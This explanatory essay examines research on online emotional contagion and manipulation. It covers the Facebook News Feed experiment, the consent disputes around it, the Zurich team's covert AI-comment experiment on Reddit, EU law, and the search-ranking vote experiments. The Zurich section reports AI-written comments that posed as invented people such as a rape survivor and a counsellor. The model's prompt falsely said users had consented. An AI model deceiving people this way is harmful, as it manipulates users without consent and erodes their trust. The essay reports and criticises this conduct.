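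The best reply is that Facebook compared large groups, and a measure that is poor for individuals can still be useful for averages. If LIWC misreads jokes equally often in both groups, the errors cancel out. The Twitter happiness project's scores, for instance, correlate at 0.51 with a Gallup survey of well-being across the 50 American states. Facebook also had nearly 200 words per person, while Panger had an average of 75.

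A noisy measure can make a large effect look small. Suppose that hiding posts changes people's words only by changing their mood, and that the correlation between words and mood is 0.1. A change of 0.02 standard deviations in words would then imply a change of 0.2 standard deviations in mood. If so, Kramer and colleagues may have underestimated the feed's effect on emotion.

However, averaging removes only random mistakes. If people match the tone of what they read without feeling any different, a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of the change in tone. When Kross and colleagues simulated larger numbers of observations, a relationship between word counts and mood appeared, but in three of six models it ran in the wrong direction. The word counts are therefore compatible with no change in mood, or with a change much larger than d = 0.02.

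Facebook later had a better measure, because users could label a post with a feeling, such as "feeling blessed". The company's study *Once more with feeling* treats those labels as the gold standard for the writer's emotion.

### Copying, envy and the mix of posts

Kramer and colleagues argue that copying can't fully explain their results. A user who merely copied the feed would write fewer negative words when Facebook hid negative posts, but would have no reason to write more positive ones.

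In a 2016 article in *Information, Communication & Society*, Galen Panger points out a flaw in this argument. Hiding one kind of post increases the other kind's share of what remains. If half of the positive posts disappear from a feed of 100, about 77 posts are left, and the negative share rises from 22% to 29%. If half of the negative posts disappear, the positive share rises from 47% to 53%, so even someone who only copied the tone of the feed would write more positive words. These figures assume that no post was both positive and negative. Overlap would weaken the objection, but Kramer told Panger in 2015 that he didn't know how many posts counted as both.

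The same flaw affects the paper's answer to the theory about envy. Kramer and colleagues say that positive posts can't be depressing for readers, since users wrote more negative words when they saw fewer of them. But if positive posts do make some people envious, hiding them would relieve the envy and reduce negative words, while the larger share of negative posts would increase them. The experiment measured only the combined effect. Panger adds that people may not want to admit their envy to friends in a post, and he cites research by Krasnova and colleagues suggesting that envy can lead people to post flattering news of their own. Positive posts could then produce more positive posts without making anyone happier.

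Facebook nevertheless took reassurance from the result. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, wrote in 2014 that the company's research showed people responding positively to friends' positive posts (quoted in Panger). The experiment supports that claim only about what people write, not how they feel.

### Would the effect spread from friend to friend?

*Despite emotions, Facebook is not contagious* argues that an effect this small would die out rather than keep passing from person to person, as "contagion" usually implies. It gives the example of a user who writes 100 words a day and has 100 friends, half of whom stop posting anything positive. According to Facebook's results, that user would write about one fewer positive word in a week. The user's friends each read some 70,000 words in that time, so they are unlikely to notice the missing one.

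The paper's numbers support this even if Facebook alters everyone's feed at once, which favours contagion. Suppose the average user loses half of the positive posts and writes 2% fewer positive words as a result. At that ratio, the 2% cut in what friends write would produce a further fall of 0.08%, and the next round would be smaller again. Together, these further rounds would add only about 4% to the original effect, so emotion would spread only slightly through the network.

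### Repeats and observational support

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment, which would hide friends' emotional posts at random and measure the effect on readers. Several other studies support the idea of emotional contagion online, but they did not manipulate anyone's feed.

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain in place of random assignment. They studied Facebook posts in the 100 largest American cities over 1,180 days. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by about 1.2% and increased the number of negative posts by about the same percentage. Moods don't cause rain, so if rain in New York changes what people post in dry Chicago, the change may have spread through their friends in New York. The researchers estimated that each extra positive post led to 1.75 more positive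 posts among the writer's friends, and each extra negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones. As a check, they confirmed that future rain had no effect on today's posts. The results were similar after they allowed for posts about the weather.

These estimates are very hard to reconcile with Facebook's experiment. In Coviello and colleagues' model, an effect of 1.75 means that if all of a person's friends each make one fewer positive post, that person makes 1.75 fewer. Taken literally, someone whose friends halved their positive posts would almost stop making positive posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, people's use of positive words fell by 2% or 3%. The comparison is loose, because one study counted posts and the other counted words, and because it applies the model to changes much larger than the roughly 1% shifts that rain causes. Even so, the gap is large enough that the rain estimates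 probably include something besides friends' moods, such as news of a storm that people in both cities followed. The two studies also aren't independent, since Kramer worked on both and both relied on LIWC.

Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, studied 3,800 Twitter users during one week of September 2014. For each tweet, they collected everything that the accounts its author followed had posted in the previous hour. Before a negative tweet, 21.6% of those posts were negative, compared with 17.3% in a baseline made by shuffling all the posts together. Before a positive tweet, 38.9% were positive, against a baseline of 34.4%. They describe the work as purely observational and call contagion a "plausible yet not exclusive explanation". Because the baseline mixes everybody's posts, the same pattern would appear without contagion if gloomy people followed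 gloomy accounts, or if users and the accounts they followed were complaining about the same football defeat.

Later writers have sometimes dropped this caution. *Financial markets as a Le Bonian crowd during boom-and-bust episodes* (2025) states that Ferrara and Yang "confirmed" the Facebook findings. Tang, Yu and Yao (2021), in *Emotional Contagion in the Online Depression Community*, also report confirming contagion, among 1,548 users of a Chinese forum, and they too relied on observation alone. People on a depression forum have much in common besides what they read there, which could explain similar emotions without contagion.

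Panger found some contrary evidence. When he asked people how they felt while browsing Facebook or Twitter, they mostly reported being calm, with slightly more negative emotion than at other times. Facebook posts were on average more positive than everyday life, but browsing them didn't make people more positive. This study was observational too, and an effect as small as the one Kramer and colleagues report could easily have gone undetected in a sample of a few hundred.

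Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) found in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* that political messages containing moral and emotional language spread further. A large preregistered replication from 2025, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, supported this and put the increase in sharing at about 13%. This doesn't show that the emotion itself spreads, because people can share an angry message without becoming angry.

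Outside researchers no longer need Facebook's cooperation to alter a feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can intercept posts and reorder or edit them before they appear, and *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a system for making controlled changes to Reddit content. Researchers can also ask volunteers about their emotions directly, as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) did on X. Sample size is the main obstacle to an exact repeat. An 80% chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.02 requires about 39,000 people in each of two groups, all of whom would have to install the extension. Detecting a d of 0.01 would require four times as many.

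## Consent disputes: Facebook in 2014 and Reddit in 2025

Facebook's emotion experiment drew no objections for more than two years because hardly anyone outside the project knew about it. Criticism began in June 2014, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper. Most critics cared less about the size of the effect, roughly one word in a thousand, than about whether and when the 689,003 people in the experiment had agreed to take part.

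### One sentence on consent

Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in one sentence. They wrote that because no researcher had read the posts, the work was consistent with the Data Use Policy that every user accepts when opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research."

Kashmir Hill of *Forbes* then checked older versions of the policy and found that Facebook had added research to it only in May 2012, as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, compiled the wording in *In re*, a case file on the study. According to EPIC, the September 2011 version listed keeping the site secure, providing location features, measuring advertising and suggesting friends as ways Facebook might use people's information, but did not mention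 research, testing or analysis. Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to "provide and enhance" its services, and that this covered research whether or not the word appeared.

The omission of "research" from the data policy was embarrassing, but adding the word earlier would have changed little. A user who read it in a list of internal operations would still not have learned that Facebook might hide friends' cheerful posts to see whether she became sadder. A data policy also covers only what a company does with information it holds, while critics mainly objected to Facebook altering what people saw.

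### Cornell and the journal

Guillory and Hancock were both at Cornell University when the experiment ran. In a statement reprinted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. Cornell's review board therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that no review was needed.

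Cornell described the two academics' role as taking part in initial discussions, analysing the results and helping to write the paper. But according to the paper's list of contributions, all three authors designed the research and only Kramer analysed the data. People who design an experiment help decide what happens to its subjects, even if they never see the data, so Cornell's reasoning looks weak.

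Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, told a reporter that the journal should not second-guess the relevant review board, according to The Laboratorium's 2014 compilation *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study*. In early July the journal published its expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma wrote that PNAS requires authors to follow the Common Rule, but that the rule had not bound Facebook when it collected the data and did not stop academics from using them. He defended the decision to publish, but called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

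That wording is much weaker than a finding of breach. *Facebook Announces Reforms To Its Research Policies* (2014) reports that James Grimmelmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland and one of the study's most outspoken critics, asked PNAS to retract the paper. The journal did not retract it and told the *Washington Post* that it did not intend to investigate further. PNAS had relied on Cornell's decision, which was only that its own professor's role was too small to need review. Nobody independent of Facebook had judged whether the experiment itself was acceptable.

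### The complaint and the inquiries

On 3 July, EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The *Facebook Study Complaint* accuses Facebook of deceiving users by not telling them that it would use their data for research and share it with outside researchers. It also accuses the company of violating a consent order, a binding settlement over earlier privacy failures. As a sanction, EPIC wanted Facebook to publish the algorithm that ranks the News Feed.

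EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* places the experiment between the proposed settlement in November 2011 and the final order in August 2012. This chronology conflicts with EPIC's charge that Facebook was already subject to the order during the experiment. The charge that Facebook shared data is also weaker if, as Cornell claimed, Hancock never had access to any.

No penalty followed, and EPIC says the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. The $5 billion fine in 2019 came from a later investigation into how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained user records.

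Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which could fine a company up to £500,000, said it would question Facebook. Out-Law News noted that the office had to work with the Irish data protection commissioner because Facebook's Irish subsidiary was responsible for all users outside the United States and Canada. The Irish commissioner announced his own inquiry. The Next Web's *Irish privacy regulator’s annual report spends just 78 words on Facebook* (2015) quotes the whole passage on the company from the Irish office's annual report for 2014. The passage covers new features, new terms and an on-site review of earlier recommendations, but does not mention the experiment. Neither regulator appears to have published a finding on it.

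### Facebook's apologies and its review panel

Kramer responded first, in a post on 29 June. He wrote that "our goal was never to upset anyone", as quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, and accepted that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety it caused. A few days later Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company had communicated the study poorly. Research Live's *Facebook controversy continues with complaint to FTC* described her statement as falling short of a full apology.

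Schroepfer (2014) made the fullest admission that October, in *Research at Facebook*. He wrote that the company should have considered non-experimental methods, had a wider and more senior group review the study, and explained more clearly why and how it did the research. He didn't say that Facebook should have asked its users. He announced clearer guidelines, training, and a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy and policy staff to review studies of sensitive subjects such as emotions.

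*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the process worked two years later. An employee first took a proposal to a research lead, a specialist trained in research ethics, who could quickly approve a routine test, such as a new button colour. Proposals about particular groups or deeply personal subjects went to five reviewers with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. Work began only if all five agreed that the benefits were clear and the risks had been addressed.

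This is a real change from 2012, and requiring unanimity is stricter than requiring a majority. But Jackman describes no rule on when users must consent to a study or be told about it afterwards. Outsiders sometimes advised on particular proposals, but Jackman mentions no guaranteed seat for anyone independent of Facebook. An American review board must have at least one member from outside its institution. A post on the bioethics blog of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) had pointed out that nobody could judge the new system without knowing who sat on the panel and when it would waive consent. The post added that ordinary review boards also make mistakes, both approving bad research and blocking good research. EPIC (2014) considered the guidelines an improvement but still wanted the algorithm made public.

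### The case against the experiment

In *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014), a post on his blog The Laboratorium, Grimmelmann argued that accepting a website's terms is nothing like consenting to research. Facebook told users nothing about the experiment's purpose or risks, and they could opt out only by avoiding the News Feed.

Nobody debriefed the users either, meaning nobody explained the experiment to them once it was over. The Common Rule calls for a debriefing, where appropriate, even if a review board has waived consent. Facebook knew whose feeds it had altered and could have shown those accounts a notice. In July 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed a similar experiment, in which it had told some couples with a compatibility score of 30% that their score was 90%. It sent them the correct score afterwards. OkCupid had lied to its users, which Facebook had not, but it was more open with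 them afterwards.

Grimmelmann also argued, in a quote reported by Netimperative, that "the study harmed participants" by changing their mood. An average effect of one word in a thousand makes serious harm to most people implausible, but it is weak evidence about the most vulnerable. About 7% of American adults have an episode of major depression in a given year. If that rate applied to Facebook's sample, around 12,000 of the roughly 172,000 people who were shown fewer positive posts had an episode that year. Facebook did not ask participants how they were. The sample may also have included teenagers, since Facebook accepts users from the age of 13 and the only stated condition for inclusion was using the site in English.

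If friends' posts alter moods, as Kramer and colleagues claimed, they had deliberately made some people feel slightly worse. If the words people posted did not reflect their feelings, the experiment was probably harmless, but it had not shown the emotional contagion claimed in its title.

The most widely applicable objection is that if a university professor can help design an experiment, leave a company to run it and then publish the results without ethics review, any academic can escape the rules by finding a corporate partner. Grimmelmann called this "IRB laundering". In July 2014, he and the legal scholar Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to PNAS, the FTC and the federal Office for Human Research Protections. In September they wrote to Maryland's attorney general, because that state's law extends the federal standards to all research on people there, whoever pays for it.

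### The case for it

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and 32 co-signatories replied in *Nature* on 16 July. EPIC quotes them as calling the experiment controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". Meyer had already argued that a review board could properly have approved the study without consent, because it posed no more risk than ordinary life and because telling people what the researchers were looking for would have changed how they behaved.

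Facebook's ordinary feed supports the first half of this argument. The company always leaves out most of what people's friends post because there is too much to show, and nobody consents to each change in the ranking. A user in the experiment saw one filtered feed instead of another. Schroepfer added that studies in 2011 had suggested friends' happy posts made people miserable. If that was true, Facebook was already harming its users, and leaving the feed alone would have been no safer than testing a change.

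This is a good argument for running some kind of test. It doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't tell people afterwards, or why it couldn't ask a large group of people to volunteer for a study of the News Feed without revealing the exact hypothesis. The argument is also strongest when a company would be willing to give either version to everyone. Facebook hid up to 90% of positive posts from some users to find out whether they would become more negative, and it had no plan to do this to everyone. That makes the experiment harder to defend than a choice between two reasonable feeds.

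Meyer and her co-signatories also warned that punishing companies for publishing would drive their research into secrecy. Facebook could have run the same test, kept the results private and faced no criticism. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, a critic of the study, shared part of this worry. She told MIT Technology Review (2014) that Facebook's lack of transparency concerned her far more than the single study: "What else does Facebook do every day? We have no idea." Her remark implies that voluntary publication was never enough, because a company chooses which results to release.

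### Do people dislike experiments, or what is in them?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues later tested whether people object to experiments as such. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine topics, including health care, driverless cars and poverty. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that he prints the steps on every doctor's badge, and others that he hangs them on posters. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to one method or the other, then adopts whichever works better. Participants often rated the randomized test as less appropriate than using either method for everyone. Education and scientific literacy made no difference.

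The psychologists Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn objected that averages can produce this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 4. If everyone rates the experiment by the policy they like less, since some patients will get it, the experiment averages 3. It scores below both policies even though nobody objected to experimenting itself. In their own six studies about company experiments, published as *Critical Condition* (2020), people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. An experiment containing an unacceptable policy was less unpopular than that policy alone.

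Meyer's group answered by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment, which removes the problem with averages. In five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) found that people often disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of both policies. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) disputed how widely this holds. Some people seem to dislike randomization itself, but how many depends on the scenario and the method.

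None of this settles the argument about Facebook. The PNAS scenarios compare two policies that most people accept, but many users would presumably have objected if Facebook had hidden their friends' good news from everyone. On Mislavsky and colleagues' account, that objection alone could explain the anger. A survey of what people object to also can't show whether users were entitled to be asked for consent.

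### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A decade later, another dispute over consent arose on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments without telling anyone. The researchers had informed the moderators only in March, after they had finished collecting data.

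The experiment began in November 2024. Its accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, many in the voices of invented people. One claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers admitted breaking that rule but said the subject was important enough to justify it, and that people would have behaved differently if they had known the comments came from an AI. They also said one of them had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

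They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- In the generic version, a language model saw only the post.
- In the personalized version, the model also received the author's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts.
- In the "community aligned" version, the researchers used a model they had trained further on comments that had previously won deltas.

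The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent, according to *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (Koebler, 2025), published by the news site 404 Media.

The researchers circulated a short unreviewed draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Personalized replies won a delta about 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The draft therefore describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people.

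That comparison is weak. The researchers randomly assigned the AI versions but not the human comments, which came from whoever chose to reply. Many forum users write a single irritated line, while the model produced a polished argument every time. The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because users or moderators had deleted the rest. If users who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates would be too high.

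Personalization made no visible difference. If the 478 posts were split evenly between the three versions, the standard error of the gap between the first two is about 4 percentage points, so the measured gap of 1 point is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −7 to +9. The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret. A comment from someone who says he survived an assault contains false testimony as well as an argument, and it's impossible to tell from the draft's results which of them changed a reader's mind. A delta is also only a public statement that a comment changed someone's view that day, made in a forum that encourages such statements, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

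The researchers reported in their draft that no user suspected the comments came from an AI, and they took this as a sign that such accounts could easily blend in. Reddit, however, said its own systems had detected many of the accounts.

### The ethics committee and the reaction

An ethics committee in the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. The university later said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the last two recommendations. They also switched from arguments based on users' values to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

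The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block the paper, saying that the findings were important and the risks minimal. The moderators disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's old discussions, without posting anything to its members. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

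| | Facebook emotion experiment | Zurich experiment on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | None beyond the general data policy | None, and against the forum's rules |
| Deception | Facebook hid real posts without saying so | Invented people and life stories, with AI as the hidden author |
| Outside review | Cornell decided that none was necessary | A committee gave advice, which the researchers did not follow |
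| Control of the platform | The experimenter owned it | The experimenters were ordinary account holders |
| Information afterwards | No notice to the people affected | The moderators published the account names |
| Publication | Published with an expression of concern | Withheld by the researchers |

The Zurich deception was worse because Reddit's users confided in and argued with people who did not exist, while Facebook's users saw a distorted selection of things their friends had really written. The Zurich researchers also had clear warnings beforehand from the committee and the forum's published rules, whereas Facebook had no review board telling it to stop in 2012.

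Control of the platform matters more for judging the danger. Nobody outside Facebook could have detected its experiment, which altered the feeds of hundreds of thousands of people in one week. The Zurich team replied to about a thousand posts, reaching the posters and however many other people read the replies, and Reddit could ban the team. However, an advertiser or a foreign government has all the access the team needed. A company that owns both a platform and a language model would have Facebook's reach and could also write to each person individually.

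Meyer's warning about secrecy applies to both cases. The Zurich team received the full punishment because it disclosed what it had done. People who run fake accounts for money or politics don't tell moderators, which is a reason to study the problem. But it only weakly supports this particular study, because researchers can measure how persuasive AI is among people who have agreed to take part.

### What European law now covers

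American law still has the gap that Verma described. The European Union has since passed two laws that are relevant to such experiments, but neither sets rules for consent.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create for elections, public debate and people's well-being, and to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they need the data to study these risks. The European Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers may request. Such a researcher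 could therefore request the results of an experiment like Facebook's, even if the company had never published them.

But the researcher has to know what data to ask for, and the data have to exist. Article 40 gives access to a platform's records but no right to run experiments on it. The Act also doesn't require a platform to get consent for its own tests or to tell users which version they saw. Users who turn off profiling can still be included in an A/B test. The extra duties don't apply to smaller services, and Reddit was not on the Commission's list of very large platforms when the Zurich team was posting.

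The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

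The requirement of significant harm would probably exclude most of the experiments described so far. Facebook's voting message was open about its purpose, and voting is not a harm. Hiding posts might count as manipulation, but a regulator would struggle to show that users who wrote one fewer positive word in a thousand had made a harmful decision. The Zurich comments were plainly deceptive, yet someone who changes her mind about a political question has not obviously suffered significant harm. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though it is doubtful that a commercial model posting to a public forum would qualify.

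The Act's recitals, the explanatory text at its front, say that harm can build up over time and give effects on health and financial interests as the main examples. If an assistant gradually changed what millions of people approve of, there might be no particular decision to point to and no injury of that kind to any one person. The ban would then be very hard to apply.

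## The search engine manipulation experiments

Epstein and Robertson avoided most of these disputes about consent by building their own search engine. All participants agreed beforehand to take part, and four of the five experiments used an election that was already over. This design made the experiments less realistic, because more than half of the 4,556 participants were choosing between foreign politicians they knew almost nothing about.

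The effects were far larger than Facebook's. In the large American experiment, the favoured candidate gained nearly 19 percentage points, while Facebook's voting message raised turnout by 0.39 points. How much of that gain would carry over to a real election depends on how much voters already know and on how the researchers convert laboratory shifts into votes. Many readers have misunderstood that conversion because of the researchers' main measure.

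### Thirty pages in different orders

The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each, split at random into three groups of 34. Subjects read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2010. They rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for that day. They then had up to 15 minutes with the mock search engine, Kadoodle, which listed 30 real web pages on five screens of six results each. Afterwards they rated the candidates and voted again.

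All subjects could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed between groups. Independent raters had scored how far each page favoured one candidate. One group saw the pages ranked from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott, another saw the reverse, and the control group saw an order that favoured neither. Most people read from the top and stop early, so a subject who saw a biased ranking might never reach a page that favoured the other candidate.

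In the first experiment, a quarter of the people shown biased results seemed to notice the bias, so Epstein and Robertson tried to mask it. In the second experiment they swapped the results in 4th and 27th place, which put one page favouring the rival on the first screen. In the third they swapped the 3rd and 28th, and nobody appeared to notice. They asked people only whether anything about the results had bothered them, because asking about bias directly might have suggested it, and then searched the answers for words such as "biased" or "slanted". They concede that this method probably missed some people who did notice.

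The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 Americans, recruited for $1 each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The fifth, which had no control group, took place in India during the 2014 parliamentary election. It used 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet cast their ballots, and the search results favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

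Epstein and Robertson's main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP). It is the percentage increase, from before the search to after it, in the number of people across all the biased groups who chose the candidate their search results favoured.

| Experiment | People with biased results | Favoured votes, before and after | VMP | Net movement, as a share of those people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31, then 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
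| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30, then 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30, then 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| United States, stronger mask | 1,400 | 701, then 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 728, then 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The San Diego figures are imprecise, and the American study is much stronger evidence. In the second San Diego experiment, a net 8 of the 34 people in the control group moved to Gillard, although their search results favoured neither candidate. In the third, the three groups' votes after the search did not differ significantly.

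Of the 1,400 Americans with biased results, 701, almost exactly half, chose the favoured candidate before they searched. Afterwards 961 did, a rise of 260. Dividing 260 by 701 gives the VMP of 37.1%, and dividing it by all 1,400 people gives a net movement of 18.6%. Comparison with the control group gives a similar result. After searching, 53.9% of the control group chose Gillard, compared with 69.9% of the people whose results favoured her, a gain of 16 points. For Abbott, the corresponding shares were 46.1% and 67.4%, a gain of 21 points. The standard error of each gain is about 2.6 points, so chance can't explain them.

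In India, only 77 more people chose the favoured candidate after the search than before it. The experiment had no control group, so it doesn't show how votes would have moved under neutral results. But people were randomly assigned results favouring one of the three candidates, so we can compare each candidate's change in the group whose results favoured him with his change in the other two. On that comparison, Gandhi and Kejriwal each gained about 4.7 points and Modi gained 6.7. Results in the other two groups favoured the candidate's rivals, so each candidate's gain over a neutral order was presumably smaller.

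Familiarity with the candidates probably explains much of the difference between the countries. On a scale from 1 to 10, the Americans rated their knowledge of Gillard and Abbott at 1.9, while the Indian voters gave their candidates between 7.7 and 8.5. In the American study, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among the few who said they knew them well.

### Where the 20% and the 80% come from

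Journalists repeated the paper's headline figure of 20%. Addady (2015) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'* that the rankings can shift undecided voters' opinions by 20%. A reader would naturally take this to mean that 20 in every 100 undecided voters change sides.

The figure matches a calculation from the Indian study, where the VMP rose from 10.6% to 19.8% after Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The published totals show a net gain of 77 supporters, so 133 people joined while 56 left. Removing the 56 lowers the favoured candidates' starting support from 728 to 672, and 133 is 19.8% of 672.

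Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company would know its users well enough to avoid showing biased results to people who would react against them. But they identified those people only from their reactions. Deleting everyone who moves the wrong way makes any treatment look effective. If 56 people had joined the favoured candidates and 56 had left them, just because some voters are fickle, VMP would be zero, but deleting the 56 who left would raise it to 8.3%.

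By coincidence, 20% is close to the net movement of 18.6% in the American study, whose voters had never had a reason to form an opinion about Tony Abbott.

The 80% figure is the VMP of one subgroup in the American study, self-described moderate Republicans. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig wrongly places it in the Indian study, but her objection to it is sound. Epstein and Robertson calculated VMP for many overlapping groups, defined by traits such as income, state and religion, and reported the extremes. Zweig compares this to throwing a fair die until a long run of sixes turns up.

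The 80% is the relative increase in the number of moderate Republicans choosing the favoured candidate, not the share of the group that changed their votes. The published confidence interval implies that about 20 chose that candidate before the search and about 36 did afterwards. The listed subgroups had at least 50 members, so even taken at face value, the result is a net shift of at most about a third of the group. Yet Zweig quotes Epstein as claiming that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" can be shifted.

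### VMP and the winning margin

Zweig mainly argues that VMP exaggerates the effect of manipulation because it adds together the effects of helping each candidate, whereas a real manipulator would help only one. She also points out that Epstein and Robertson correctly define VMP as a percentage increase in supporters, but later call it the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. She is right that these are different measures, since that proportion was 18.6% in the American study, half of the VMP.

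However, she goes too far in saying that adding the effects makes no sense for two candidates. VMP adds the gains from both groups but also divides by the supporters in both, so the result is a kind of average. Adding the gains also largely cancels out the drift seen in the American control group, which moved towards Gillard by about 6 points, perhaps because the pages made a better case for her. This drift increased the gain in the group whose results favoured her and reduced the gain in Abbott's group by a similar amount, so the net movement of 18.6% matches the average gain over the control group.

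VMP also gives the right answer in the use for which Epstein and Robertson designed it. They estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn in a race between two candidates as

W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. With T voters in total, the derivation is as follows.

1. The number of undecided voters online is T × i × u.
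2. If they are evenly split, half of them already lean towards the favoured candidate, which is T × i × u ÷ 2.
3. VMP is the percentage increase in that number, so T × i × u × VMP ÷ 2 people switch.
4. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two votes. The margin therefore changes by T × i × u × VMP, or i × u × VMP as a share of all voters.

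VMP is twice the share of undecided voters who switch, and each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the formula needs no further correction. In Epstein and Robertson's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%. Out of a million voters, 80,000 are online and undecided, and 40,000 of them lean towards the favoured candidate at first. A VMP of 25% adds a quarter to that number, so 10,000 people switch to the candidate and the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 2% of the electorate.

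The algebra is correct, but the formula works only under several assumptions:

- Every undecided voter who is online looks up the candidates and sees the biased results.
- They respond as strongly as paid volunteers did to a fixed set of pages.
- The change lasts until election day, and they vote.
- News, adverts and conversations don't pull them back.
- They are evenly split to begin with.

Epstein and Robertson call their assumptions fairly conservative, though they also label W a maximum. If only half of the undecided voters saw the results and half of the effect had faded by election day, the 2% in the example would shrink to 0.5%. Epstein and Robertson speculate that repeated exposure might instead strengthen the effect.

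They also describe the effect of Fox News as small next to theirs, but they are comparing a share of all votes with a percentage increase among undecided voters. Other researchers estimated that Fox News had moved between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. In the paper's own example, 10,000 people in a million switch, which is 1% of the electorate, and only if every undecided voter online sees the biased results.

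### Why the formula fails for three candidates

Epstein and Robertson say that W in a three-way race is between 75% and 100% of its value for two candidates. The lower limit seems to come from a mistake. It is meant to apply when voters start out split evenly three ways, but the calculation still gives the favoured candidate half of the undecided voters. If he starts with a third of them, T × i × u × VMP ÷ 3 people switch to him. If they come equally from both rivals, each switch adds one vote to his total and takes half a vote from each of theirs, so his lead over either grows by 1.5 votes. Multiplying the number of switches by 1.5 gives a lower limit of 50%, not 75%. W could be lower still if he started with less than a third or took votes mainly from the weaker rival.

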